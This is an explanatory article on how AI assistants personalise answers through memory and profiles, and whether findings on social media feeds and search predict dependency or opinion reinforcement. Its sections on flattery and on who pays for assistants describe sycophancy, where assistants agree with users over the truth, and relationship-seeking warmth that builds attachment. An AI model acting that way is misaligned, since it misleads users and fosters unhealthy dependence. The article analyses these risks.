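# Risks of personalising AI assistants: dependency, opinion reinforcement, and the limits of comparisons with social media and search

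## How an AI assistant is personalised, and what people fear from it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that produces text in response to the text it receives. Early assistants began every conversation with no information about the user. Since 2024 the companies have added features that carry details from one conversation into the next, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

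Personalisation here means that a system changes its behaviour for one user because of information it holds or infers about that user. Critics mainly worry that people will come to depend on an assistant that fits them so closely, and that an assistant which adapts to a person's opinions will harden those opinions. Many argue from the effects they attribute to social media feeds and search engines. How far these worries are justified depends partly on how the software works, which is simpler than the word "memory" suggests.

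### How one remark changes a later answer

Suppose that a user, while asking for help with a household budget, writes: "I have just left my job."

The system first has to extract the remark, which means picking it out of the conversation as worth keeping. In the memory feature that OpenAI launched in April 2024, the model did this during the conversation by sending a short note to a storage tool, perhaps "User has recently left their job". The wording matters because a note that read "User is unemployed" would contain an inference, which would be false if the user had left for another job.

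The assistant then stores the note in a list attached to the user's account, separate from the conversation. According to OpenAI's user guide, *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory that the system saved from it. Such a list goes out of date, since a note containing the word "recently" will still contain it two years later. According to *Dreaming*, a product announcement of June 2026, OpenAI has therefore moved to a background process that works through many past conversations and rewrites a summary over time. For example, the process changes an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore into one about a trip the user has made.

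Some weeks later the user opens a new conversation and asks where to go on holiday in October. The system selects the stored items that seem relevant to the question, a step called retrieval. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, only when context is likely to improve the answer. The system then inserts the selected text into the model's input alongside the question. This makes the input longer but does not change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training.

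This changes the answer. The assistant might favour cheap destinations, or propose a month's travel because the user has no employer to ask for leave. The user did not mention the job in this conversation and may not realise why the assistant made these suggestions.

The companies' own examples follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a person who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. The June 2026 announcement gives a longer example, about a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT proposed the usual sights and food markets. With memory, it proposed wildlife parks and air-conditioned gardens, and moved the food markets down the list because the user disliked cramped seating. Memory removed options as well as adding them, which is helpful in planning a holiday but might not be on a political question.

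### Four routes to a personal answer

Besides using memory, an assistant can adapt to a user within a single conversation, which is the simplest form of personalisation. The model's input includes what the user has already written in that chat, so the remark about the job would affect the answer to a holiday question asked ten minutes later. This happens even if nothing is stored, and the effect ends when the conversation does.

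Memory-based personalisation, the process just described, puts stored facts or summaries from earlier conversations into the input. Profile-based personalisation uses a description of the user gathered in advance from sources such as surveys, account data or custom instructions. Custom instructions are the user's standing directions on what the assistant should take into account and how it should respond. Products mix the two approaches. ChatGPT's memory, for example, can draw on past chats and saved memories as well as custom instructions, uploaded files and connected services such as Gmail.

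Training on an individual's ratings changes the model, not just its input. Developers routinely use preference fine-tuning, which is further training on people's choices between answers. They usually pool the choices of many raters, so everyone gets the same model. If they keep each person's choices separate, they can fit a model, or a component of one, to that person. OpenAI also trains its models on customers' chats, which users can switch off, but nothing in its account of this suggests a separate model for each customer.

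Evidence about one way of personalising an assistant may not apply to another. An experiment that adds a ten-line profile to a model's input gives the model much less information about the user than two years of conversation would, and it is quite different from retraining the model on one person's approval.

### What current products keep

Claude saves memory as a set of short topic files while the user chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a project deadline has moved to September. The next conversation starts from the new date, though the user never asked Claude to remember it. As of August 2026, memory is on by default for individual customers, including free users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude leaves health, religion, politics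 and similar subjects out of memory unless the user chooses to include them, and it leaves out criminal history, immigration status and financial account numbers even if the user asks it to save them.

Google's Gemini refers to past chats in a similar way. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that Google extended the feature to non-paying users worldwide in February 2026. The setting is on by default in Britain and Canada, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* and *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. A separate feature, Personal Intelligence, goes beyond conversations and can use a person's email, photographs, search records and YouTube history. In March 2026 Google offered it to adult subscribers in the United States who opted in, with a button to regenerate an answer without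 personalisation.

ChatGPT users can read a summary of what the system may use to personalise responses, and can sometimes see which past chat or file contributed to a response. OpenAI cautions that neither display is complete. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but does not delete its source. Users can compare a personalised answer with an ordinary one by opening a temporary chat and choosing the unpersonalised option.

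### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts to find out what the assistant's memory stores in practice. They relied on the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. Eighty regular users, recruited through the research platform Prolific, requested their ChatGPT records and donated them to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and nearly three quarters were men. Sixty-five of the 80 had memory entries.

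The system had created most of the entries without being asked. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", and found them in only 84 cases, or 4%. They attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT acting on its own. That figure is probably inexact, because the trigger words they list are English while many participants wrote in other languages, and a word like "save" can appear in a message that has nothing to do with memory. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's account, in which the saved-memories feature relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember. But even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have created about four fifths of the entries without being asked.

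Of the memory entries, 28% held personal data as the GDPR defines it, which includes details as ordinary as a name. Seven per cent held data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health, although OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to record sensitive information proactively. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories. It agreed 93% of the time on whether an entry described the user's state of mind, a question closer to the fears about personalisation. About half of the entries (52%) did, and of these, 73% recorded desires, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs. Beliefs of any kind, including beliefs about oneself, therefore appeared in roughly 6% of all entries.

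Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what users had written, but this number measures word overlap between an entry and the user's whole recorded history, and overlap is easier to find in a long history. When they compared entries only with the message that triggered them, the overlap fell to 47%. In a stricter test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the record. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. Taken at face value, though, the ratings imply that about three of a typical user's thirty or so entries are doubtful.

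All of this concerns the older list of saved memories. A background process now supplements or replaces that list. It draws on far more conversation and produces a running summary instead of separate notes, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

### Flattery, warmth and habit

Personalisation usually occurs alongside other influences on users, and arguments about it often wrongly attribute their effects to it. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Relationship-seeking behaviour is a model's use of warmth, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest to encourage a social bond. An exposure effect is a change that repeated use causes, whether or not the system is personalised.

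An assistant can personalise an answer without flattery, warmth or a history of use. Suppose the user who left her job is thinking of putting her savings into a café. On her first day with an assistant, she fills in a profile and asks about the café, and gets a dry answer advising her against the lease because her savings would cover only four months' rent. Another assistant is sycophantic without personalisation if it has no information about her and calls the café a brilliant idea, as it would for anyone who asked.

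Or the assistant might tell her frankly that the café will probably fail, but add that it had been looking forward to their talk and has worries of its own. If it talks this way to every user, the behaviour is relationship-seeking but neither sycophantic nor personalised. Or she might consult a blunt assistant with no memory every evening for half a year and find that she can no longer make a decision without it. Her dependence would then come from repeated use, so switching off personalisation would not have prevented it.

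Commercial assistants can combine all four, and each may strengthen the others. For example, an assistant can use stored details to flatter a user, and a pleasant manner brings people back. If a survey finds that long-standing users of a personalised assistant feel closer to it than newcomers do, that result does not show which of the four is responsible. The difference could also arise because people who feel close to an assistant are the ones who go on using it.

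### The case for personalising

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues set out the benefits and risks in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), before the large public assistants offered this kind of personalisation. Their case for it begins with how models are trained without it. Developers had been fine-tuning models on the judgements of small groups of paid raters, typically fewer than 100 people, and in one project five contractors supplied half of the data. A model trained this way reflects some people's tastes and values and applies them to everyone, which Kirk and colleagues call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". One such system, when asked what a wedding looks like, gave priority to Western and American customs. If they are right, an assistant that isn't personalised is fitted to other people rather than neutral.

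The more everyday argument for personalisation is that it makes an assistant more useful. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, the model lists the kinds of part that might be needed and leaves the user to check compatibility, whereas with memory it names a trigger that fits the user's camera and housing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, adds that personalisation can improve access by matching teaching materials to what a learner already understands and by helping people with disabilities communicate.

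But many questions can be answered well without personal knowledge. Dash and colleagues rewrote 36 personal queries in general terms. For example, a confession about needing to give up cannabis became a question about strategies for quitting. Annotators judged the answers to be just as useful in about nine cases out of ten. The sample is small, but it suggests that personalisation mainly helps with questions like the camera one, where the right answer depends on who is asking.

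Kirk and colleagues set many of the benefits beside a matching risk, and some of the pairs share a single mechanism:

| Level | Benefit | Risk set against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency | Effort of giving feedback |
| Individual | Usefulness | Addiction and over-reliance; homogenisation and bias reinforcement |
| Individual | Autonomy | Profiling and crude assumptions about identity |
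| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Treating the system as human; loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion and accessibility | Unequal access |
| Society | Diversity and representation | Polarisation |
| Society | Wider participation in development | Malicious use |
| Society | Productivity | Job displacement |

Kirk and colleagues also list environmental costs as a risk to society. They presented the list as a first version that would need revising once the technology existed, because it draws on earlier work about language models, recommender systems and social media rather than on trials of personalised assistants.

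### Dependency and opinion reinforcement as causal claims

"Dependency" covers several things that researchers measure separately. Attachment is a felt bond with the assistant, such as feeling sad when conversations end. Reliance is turning to the assistant and acting on what it says, and over-reliance is doing so when the advice is bad. Dependency is attachment or reliance that persists even though it brings the user no benefit or does harm. One of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues print describes a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. To judge whether this reliance was also dependency, we would need to know how good the advice was and what else the person could have done.

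Kirk and colleagues argued that usefulness leads to dependency, because people use a system more when it fits them better, and that a company that sells attention has reason to encourage this. Gabriel and colleagues described a "frictionless" relationship, in which an assistant tuned to please spares its user the disagreements that come with human company, and the user eventually withdraws from other people. They also separated emotional dependence, where losing the assistant would be painful, from material dependence, which requires no affection and where losing the assistant would leave the user worse off in practical terms. Their example of material dependence is a visually impaired person who forgoes a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around a city, and who would be stranded if the developer withdrew it.

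Opinion reinforcement means that using the system makes a person's existing view more extreme or more certain. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the assistant learns from a person's feedback and behaviour and shades its answers towards that person's outlook, which encourages the ordinary human tendency to read information as confirming existing beliefs. A year earlier, Kirk and colleagues had only indirect evidence. They cited research on social media and models that repeated users' opinions back to them, which is sycophancy and needs no stored information. On social media, reinforcement is usually blamed on the recommender system, software that selects and orders existing items such as posts or videos for each user. The fear is that this creates a filter bubble, a narrow range of information that results from the system's personalised selection rather than the user's own choices.

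Both fears can be tested by comparing people who get personalised answers with similar people who don't. If personalisation causes dependency, people with it switched on should become more dependent than those with it switched off after using the same assistant for the same length of time. If both groups change equally, the cause is exposure or something else they share. Opinion reinforcement requires three steps. The system must hold or infer the person's view, its answers must lean towards that view, and the person must then become more extreme or more certain than someone who received unpersonalised answers. If any step doesn't happen, this version of the claim fails. Anthropic addresses the first step by keeping politics out of Claude's memory by default, though a system may still infer a person's politics from other details.

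Different methods test different links. An audit sends controlled questions to a system and compares the answers given to different users or profiles, so it can show that answers lean. Researchers can run one cheaply with simulated users, language models that play the part of people. Neither method can show that a real person's mind has changed. For that, researchers need to measure people, and they usually report the result in standard deviations (SD), a standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by that spread:

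d = (average with personalisation − average without) / SD

If attachment scores on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the personalised group averages 0.3 points higher, the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. A small average effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, particularly if a few people account for most of it.

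## What research on social media and search found

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the idea of the filter bubble in 2011. He argued that websites were starting to choose information for each person based on past behaviour, and that people would miss things they needed to know without realising it. In one of his examples, from the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" received news reports about the protests, while others received links to travel agencies (recounted in Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*).

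The example does not show how often such differences occur or what causes them. Results may differ because two people live in different cities, or because the search engine updated its index between searches. People also narrow their own reading. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) separates three ideas that people often merge in public debate. Selective exposure is the tendency to choose political information that fits one's existing beliefs. An echo chamber is a setting in which most of the available information agrees with a person's views, often because of what that person chooses to search for and whom they follow. A filter bubble comes from the software's selection. Any of these would lead a conservative to read mostly conservative news, so that pattern alone does not show whether the software is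 responsible.

### Web search

Hannák's team published the first version of their search study in 2013. They recruited 200 people with Google accounts through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them all run the same searches. They controlled for time, location and differences between data centres' results. They also had to allow for the effect of one search on the next. When they searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" from a computer in Boston, Google's results for the second search included shops in Hawaii.

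After these corrections, Hannák and colleagues attributed differences in 11.7% of Google results to personalisation, or roughly one link on a page of ten. The figure was 15.8% on Microsoft's Bing, where they tested 100 users. The differences were more common towards the bottom of the page. They were also more common for politics, news and local businesses, so the average understates personalisation on the subjects that worried Pariser.

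To find out what affected Google's results, the team created accounts that differed in only one respect, such as the stated profile, the browser or the history of searches and clicks, and ran 120 searches from them. Only the computer's location and whether the user was logged in made a measurable difference. Past searches and clicks had no measurable effect, although new accounts cannot reproduce years of real searching.

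Some estimates of search personalisation are much higher. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites a study in which only 53% of results appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised searches. But that study removed personalisation by using Startpage and Tor, which hide the user's identity and location, so its figure may partly reflect ordinary differences in results between places.

None of these comparisons measured whether the results favoured the user's politics. Robertson and colleagues did, using a browser extension that saved the Google results on volunteers' screens during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. It captured about 333,000 results pages, from 276 people in the first year and 459 in the second. The researchers gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They then compared the average scores of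 strong Republicans and strong Democrats at three points:

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they opened from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap between what Google showed the two groups was about as wide as the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The gap between what they read overall was as wide as the one between Fox News and Breitbart. The small gap in search results largely reflected differences in what people searched for and in characteristics such as age. If Google had been putting partisans in filter bubbles, the first row of the table should have shown a large gap.

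Search may widen the political range of a news site's audience. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread on a political scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 3.59 for visitors who came through Google and 2.92 for those who came in other ways. But Google's ranking may not be the cause, because people may look for different things when they search than when they visit a site directly.

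### YouTube recommendations

Software can steer people more through recommended videos than through search, because the user does not have to type a query. Around 2019, many commentators believed that YouTube was leading viewers towards more and more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by estimating what viewers would have watched if they had followed only the recommendations.

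They took the viewing histories of 125 real users from a large American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, they set up four automated accounts, or bots, which all watched the first 60 videos in that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person's choices and followed fixed rules. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, while the others picked at random from the sidebar or the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

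preference = partisanship of the user's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

The number was positive for all three rules, which means that people chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. It was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. The recommendations moved these viewers towards milder videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

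These results are strong evidence against the claim that recommendations automatically lead users into extremism, at least after YouTube changed its system in 2019. They do not show that recommendations are harmless, because earlier recommendations may have helped form the habits in a real user's history, and a bot that picks at random does not behave like a person who looks for the angriest title.

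### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Studies that use bots cannot measure whether feeds change people's opinions. In the largest attempt to measure this, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, altered the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 American election.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median American adult user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Facebook therefore had something resembling an echo chamber, though a less complete one than critics had described. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics.

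The researchers then spent three months ranking like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 people. Those sources' share of content fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from sources with the opposite leaning rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning.

The team measured eight political attitudes after the election. These included affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the opposing party compared with warmth towards one's own, and others closer to opinion reinforcement, such as ideological extremity. None of the eight changed measurably. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. Participants saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely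 to react to the ones they did see, which suggests that part of the demand for agreement comes from users.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested the more familiar proposal of replacing the ranked feed with one that shows the newest posts first. The experiment covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but neither their polarisation nor their other main attitudes changed significantly over three months.

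The change of feed did not remove the filter bubble either. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the share of content from like-minded sources on Facebook fell only from 53.7% to 48.1%, and that the share from the other side also fell. Participants still had the same friends and groups. In a third experiment, the project removed reshared posts. Polarisation again stayed about the same, though participants' knowledge of the news declined slightly.

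A later paper from the same project, published in July 2026, studied the effect of removing content from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods. Most users had rarely seen such content, and removing it did not measurably change beliefs, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The misinformation researcher who wrote the article warns that platforms may use the result to clear themselves of blame.

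### The case against the Facebook studies

The most specific criticism concerns the algorithmic feed used as the control. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, and had not reported the changes. They found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period, so the temporary changes may account for much of the difference.

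This undermines any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on polarisation less, since the researchers randomly assigned people to the two feeds and the groups still ended up with similar attitudes. But if Meta had already toned down the ranked feed, there was less harm to undo by switching it off. The researchers stand by their results, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (2024), and the public still knows little about what each emergency change did.

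Critics also object to Meta's role in the project. Courthouse News reports that the company paid for the study and supplied 12 of the co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication. Michael Wagner, the academic who assessed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Others argue in *The Politics of Social Media Research*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the experiments are not substantial enough to outweigh evidence from inside the company.

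Even a fully independent experiment of this kind could have missed slow effects. Participants had used Facebook for years before the researchers changed their feeds, and three months may not be long enough to undo the effects of those years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that increasing agreeable content may not simply have the opposite effect to reducing it. They did not test an increase, for ethical reasons.

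A feed may also affect a whole society. The experiments changed one person's feed but not those of their friends and family. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, which would affect everyone, including people in the experimental group. A comparison between individuals cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups equally.

An average can also hide a harmed minority. Suppose that a feed made 2% of its users more hostile by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. The average change would be:

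0.02 × 1 SD = 0.02 SD

That is about the smallest change in affective polarisation that Nyhan's team could have detected. The team also looked for vulnerable groups, comparing people by age, political extremity and other traits. None of the 272 planned comparisons was significant after correction. This makes it less likely that a large, easily identified group was affected, but the comparisons would miss affected people who have none of the measured traits in common.

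Cunningham (2023) tried to quantify these gaps. The surveys took place on average six weeks into the experiments, and by Cunningham's account the changes reduced the political content a person saw on Facebook by about 15%. Allowing for these limits, and for friends and family who were not treated, Cunningham guessed that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments would measure. An effect too small for them to detect, say 0.03 standard deviations, could then correspond to a total effect of 0.3 or 0.6. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, so the null results are compatible with a large contribution from social media.

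Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise. Polarisation in the United States had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries with the same platforms show no consistent increase. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan material. I think the Facebook experiments rule out quick, large effects on the average user, and that the argument about slow effects has to rest on other evidence.

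### Experiments on X

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did change political attitudes. Two of them did not need the company's cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied people's exposure to hostile content rather than to like-minded sources. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as contempt for the other party or support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added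 more of them for others.

The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the national trend. The estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect. The survey also came the day after the experiment ended. Northeastern University reports that the version *Science* published in 2025 also found changes of about 2 degrees.

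In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of five alternative rankings, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking, for example, favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another added news from reliable outlets with varied politics. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

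That reduction is about as large as the effects that the Facebook experiments could not distinguish from zero. The headlines "feeds do not polarise" and "better feeds reduce polarisation" may therefore describe effects of nearly the same size. Stray's team could change feeds only on desktop, and they expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone.

Both experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking that X was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About three quarters of the users had previously been on the algorithmic feed and the rest on the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching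 the algorithm on and switching it off.

As on Facebook, switching off X's algorithmic feed made no significant difference to users' political attitudes, but switching it on moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, those who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party allegiance.

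The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. The activists' posts would then appear in a chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off would not remove its influence. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect it. This explanation is uncertain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not record.

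This is the best evidence that a working feed algorithm can change opinions, but it only partly fits the filter bubble theory. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents. A filter bubble, which gives each user more of their own side, would have shown Democrats less conservative material. The opinion changes did seem concentrated among Republicans and independents, who were presumably more receptive, though Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small for a reliable comparison. A feed can move all its users' opinions in the same direction, and those who already lean that way may move furthest.

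### Time spent and compulsive use

The evidence that ranked feeds keep people on a platform is stronger than the evidence that they change opinions. When Guess and colleagues switched participants to a chronological feed, time on Facebook and Instagram fell substantially, and Iyer notes that participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On X, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

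People may use a better-chosen feed more because they enjoy it, so longer use is not necessarily compulsive. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, explains how use could also rise without enjoyment. A recommender system learns from clicks and viewing time, which reflect quick reactions more than considered wishes. If someone stops to look at an upsetting video, the system treats this as interest and supplies another, even if the person would rather not have seen the first. Their reaction to the new video then becomes further training data. Lerman offers this as a theory, supported by earlier research, and acknowledges that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains disputed.

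To show compulsion, researchers have to compare what people do with what they would choose on reflection. For example, they can offer users a way to limit their own future use and see whether they accept it and then use the platform less. The ranking experiments did not do this. They also found little evidence that ranking makes the average user unhappy. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being over seven weeks, and Stray and colleagues found none over six months. A more pleasant feed is not necessarily less absorbing, since the alternative rankings in Stray's experiment reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes.

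### How firm the findings are

Researchers have firmly established that ranking changes what people see and how long they stay, and that users' own choices account for much of the partisan slant in what they read. In experiments in 2020, temporary changes to Facebook's feed had little or no effect on the average participant's attitudes.

The evidence on whether feeds change opinions over longer periods is mixed. Findings depend on the platform, the content that the ranking promotes, and whether researchers study people before or after they have built up a list of accounts to follow. The ranking experiments also do not establish how much social media use is compulsive.

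Research does not support the popular beliefs that Google shows partisans very different news or that YouTube's recommendations, at least since 2019, draw the typical viewer into extremism. The claim that social media caused most of America's polarisation is harder to test, but the timing of the rise in polarisation is evidence against it.

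## Deciding whether those findings carry over to assistants

Feeds, search engines and assistants all adapt to their users, and large companies run most of them. That resemblance is too loose to support a prediction about how assistants will affect people. An effect carries over only if whatever caused it is also present in the assistant. A careful reader can check this in four steps:

1. Name the mechanism that caused the effect in the older system, precisely enough that the explanation could turn out to be wrong.
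2. List the conditions that the mechanism needs.
3. Check whether the assistant meets each condition.
4. Look for direct evidence from people who use assistants, which counts for more than any comparison.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which positive feedback on expressions of moral outrage made social media users more likely to express outrage again. This effect depends on an audience that sees what a person writes and visibly approves. A private conversation with an assistant has no audience, so the study gives no reason to expect assistants to make people angrier. The assistant's own approval might affect people as likes do, but that is a separate claim about sycophancy that needs its own evidence.

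Assistants could still be unsafe even if the findings about feeds do not carry over to them. They can do things that no feed can, and research on feeds could not have detected the effects.

### Selecting posts and writing answers

A feed orders items that already exist, which limits how closely it can fit any one person, whereas an assistant writes a new answer each time. According to Li and colleagues, an assistant can change the emphasis, give a new justification or reword an argument to suit the conversation. If a user rejects one argument for a higher minimum wage, the next reply can address that objection.

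Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalised models but warns that they could produce stronger filter bubbles than recommender systems do. A recommender affects which articles a person finds, whereas a language model also analyses and summarises them. Two people could therefore get different accounts of the same article.

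But an assistant can also broaden what a person reads. It can set out both sides of an argument in a paragraph, and users can ask it to, whereas a feed cannot add the best counter-argument to a post that lacks one. Because assistants write their answers, large effects are more plausible, but they could go in either direction.

### Clicks and disclosures

Feeds estimate people's interests from clicks, follows and viewing time, whereas assistants receive much more explicit information. A feed might register that the woman who left her job watches a lot of videos about cafés, but she might tell an assistant that she wants to open one, has little money and is afraid of looking for another office job. Li and colleagues add that an assistant can ask questions to find out more.

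The details a user shares with an assistant improve its advice, but they also show which arguments would work on her. Stated goals also have an advantage over clicks, which Lerman argued reflect quick reactions more than considered wishes. A user can tell an assistant that she wants to stop reading upsetting news at night, while a feed that learns only from her viewing would not detect that goal.

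But an assistant often gets only one side of a story. Li and colleagues imagine a user who repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply could be sympathetic and reasonable, yet over many sessions the assistant could make it harder for the user to consider other interpretations. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate and have no evidence that it is common.

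Li and colleagues note that language models can infer people's private characteristics from ordinary text. They add that this does not show that every assistant builds a profile from these inferences.

### A private exchange

In a private chat with an assistant, a user has less reason to perform for political allies and can concede a point without embarrassment. But nobody else is there to object. When someone posts a conspiracy theory on Facebook, a cousin may argue with it, but the cousin will not see it in a chat with an assistant.

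Private conversations are also harder for outsiders to study. *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, by Miranda Bogen, recalls that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying the role of personalised advertising in spreading misinformation. Facebook said the research violated users' privacy, which the researchers disputed. Bogen, who worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, expects access to be even harder when people treat a chatbot as a confidant. Even researchers who obtain samples of replies may miss an assumption the assistant carried over from an earlier conversation.

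### Who pays for assistants

The usual explanation for harmful feeds is that platforms earn more from advertising when people stay longer, so they rank posts by how much reaction each is likely to get, and hostile posts get a lot. An audit by Milli and colleagues, quoted in Asia Times, supports part of this explanation. It found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups, compared with a chronological feed.

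Developers fine-tune assistants on raters' preferences, not on that measure alone. Raters have little reason to prefer an answer that angers them, but they may well prefer one that agrees with them. Li and colleagues cite research in which training on preferences sometimes favoured answers that matched a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Assistants are therefore more likely to flatter users than to provoke them, and this could happen even in a product without advertising.

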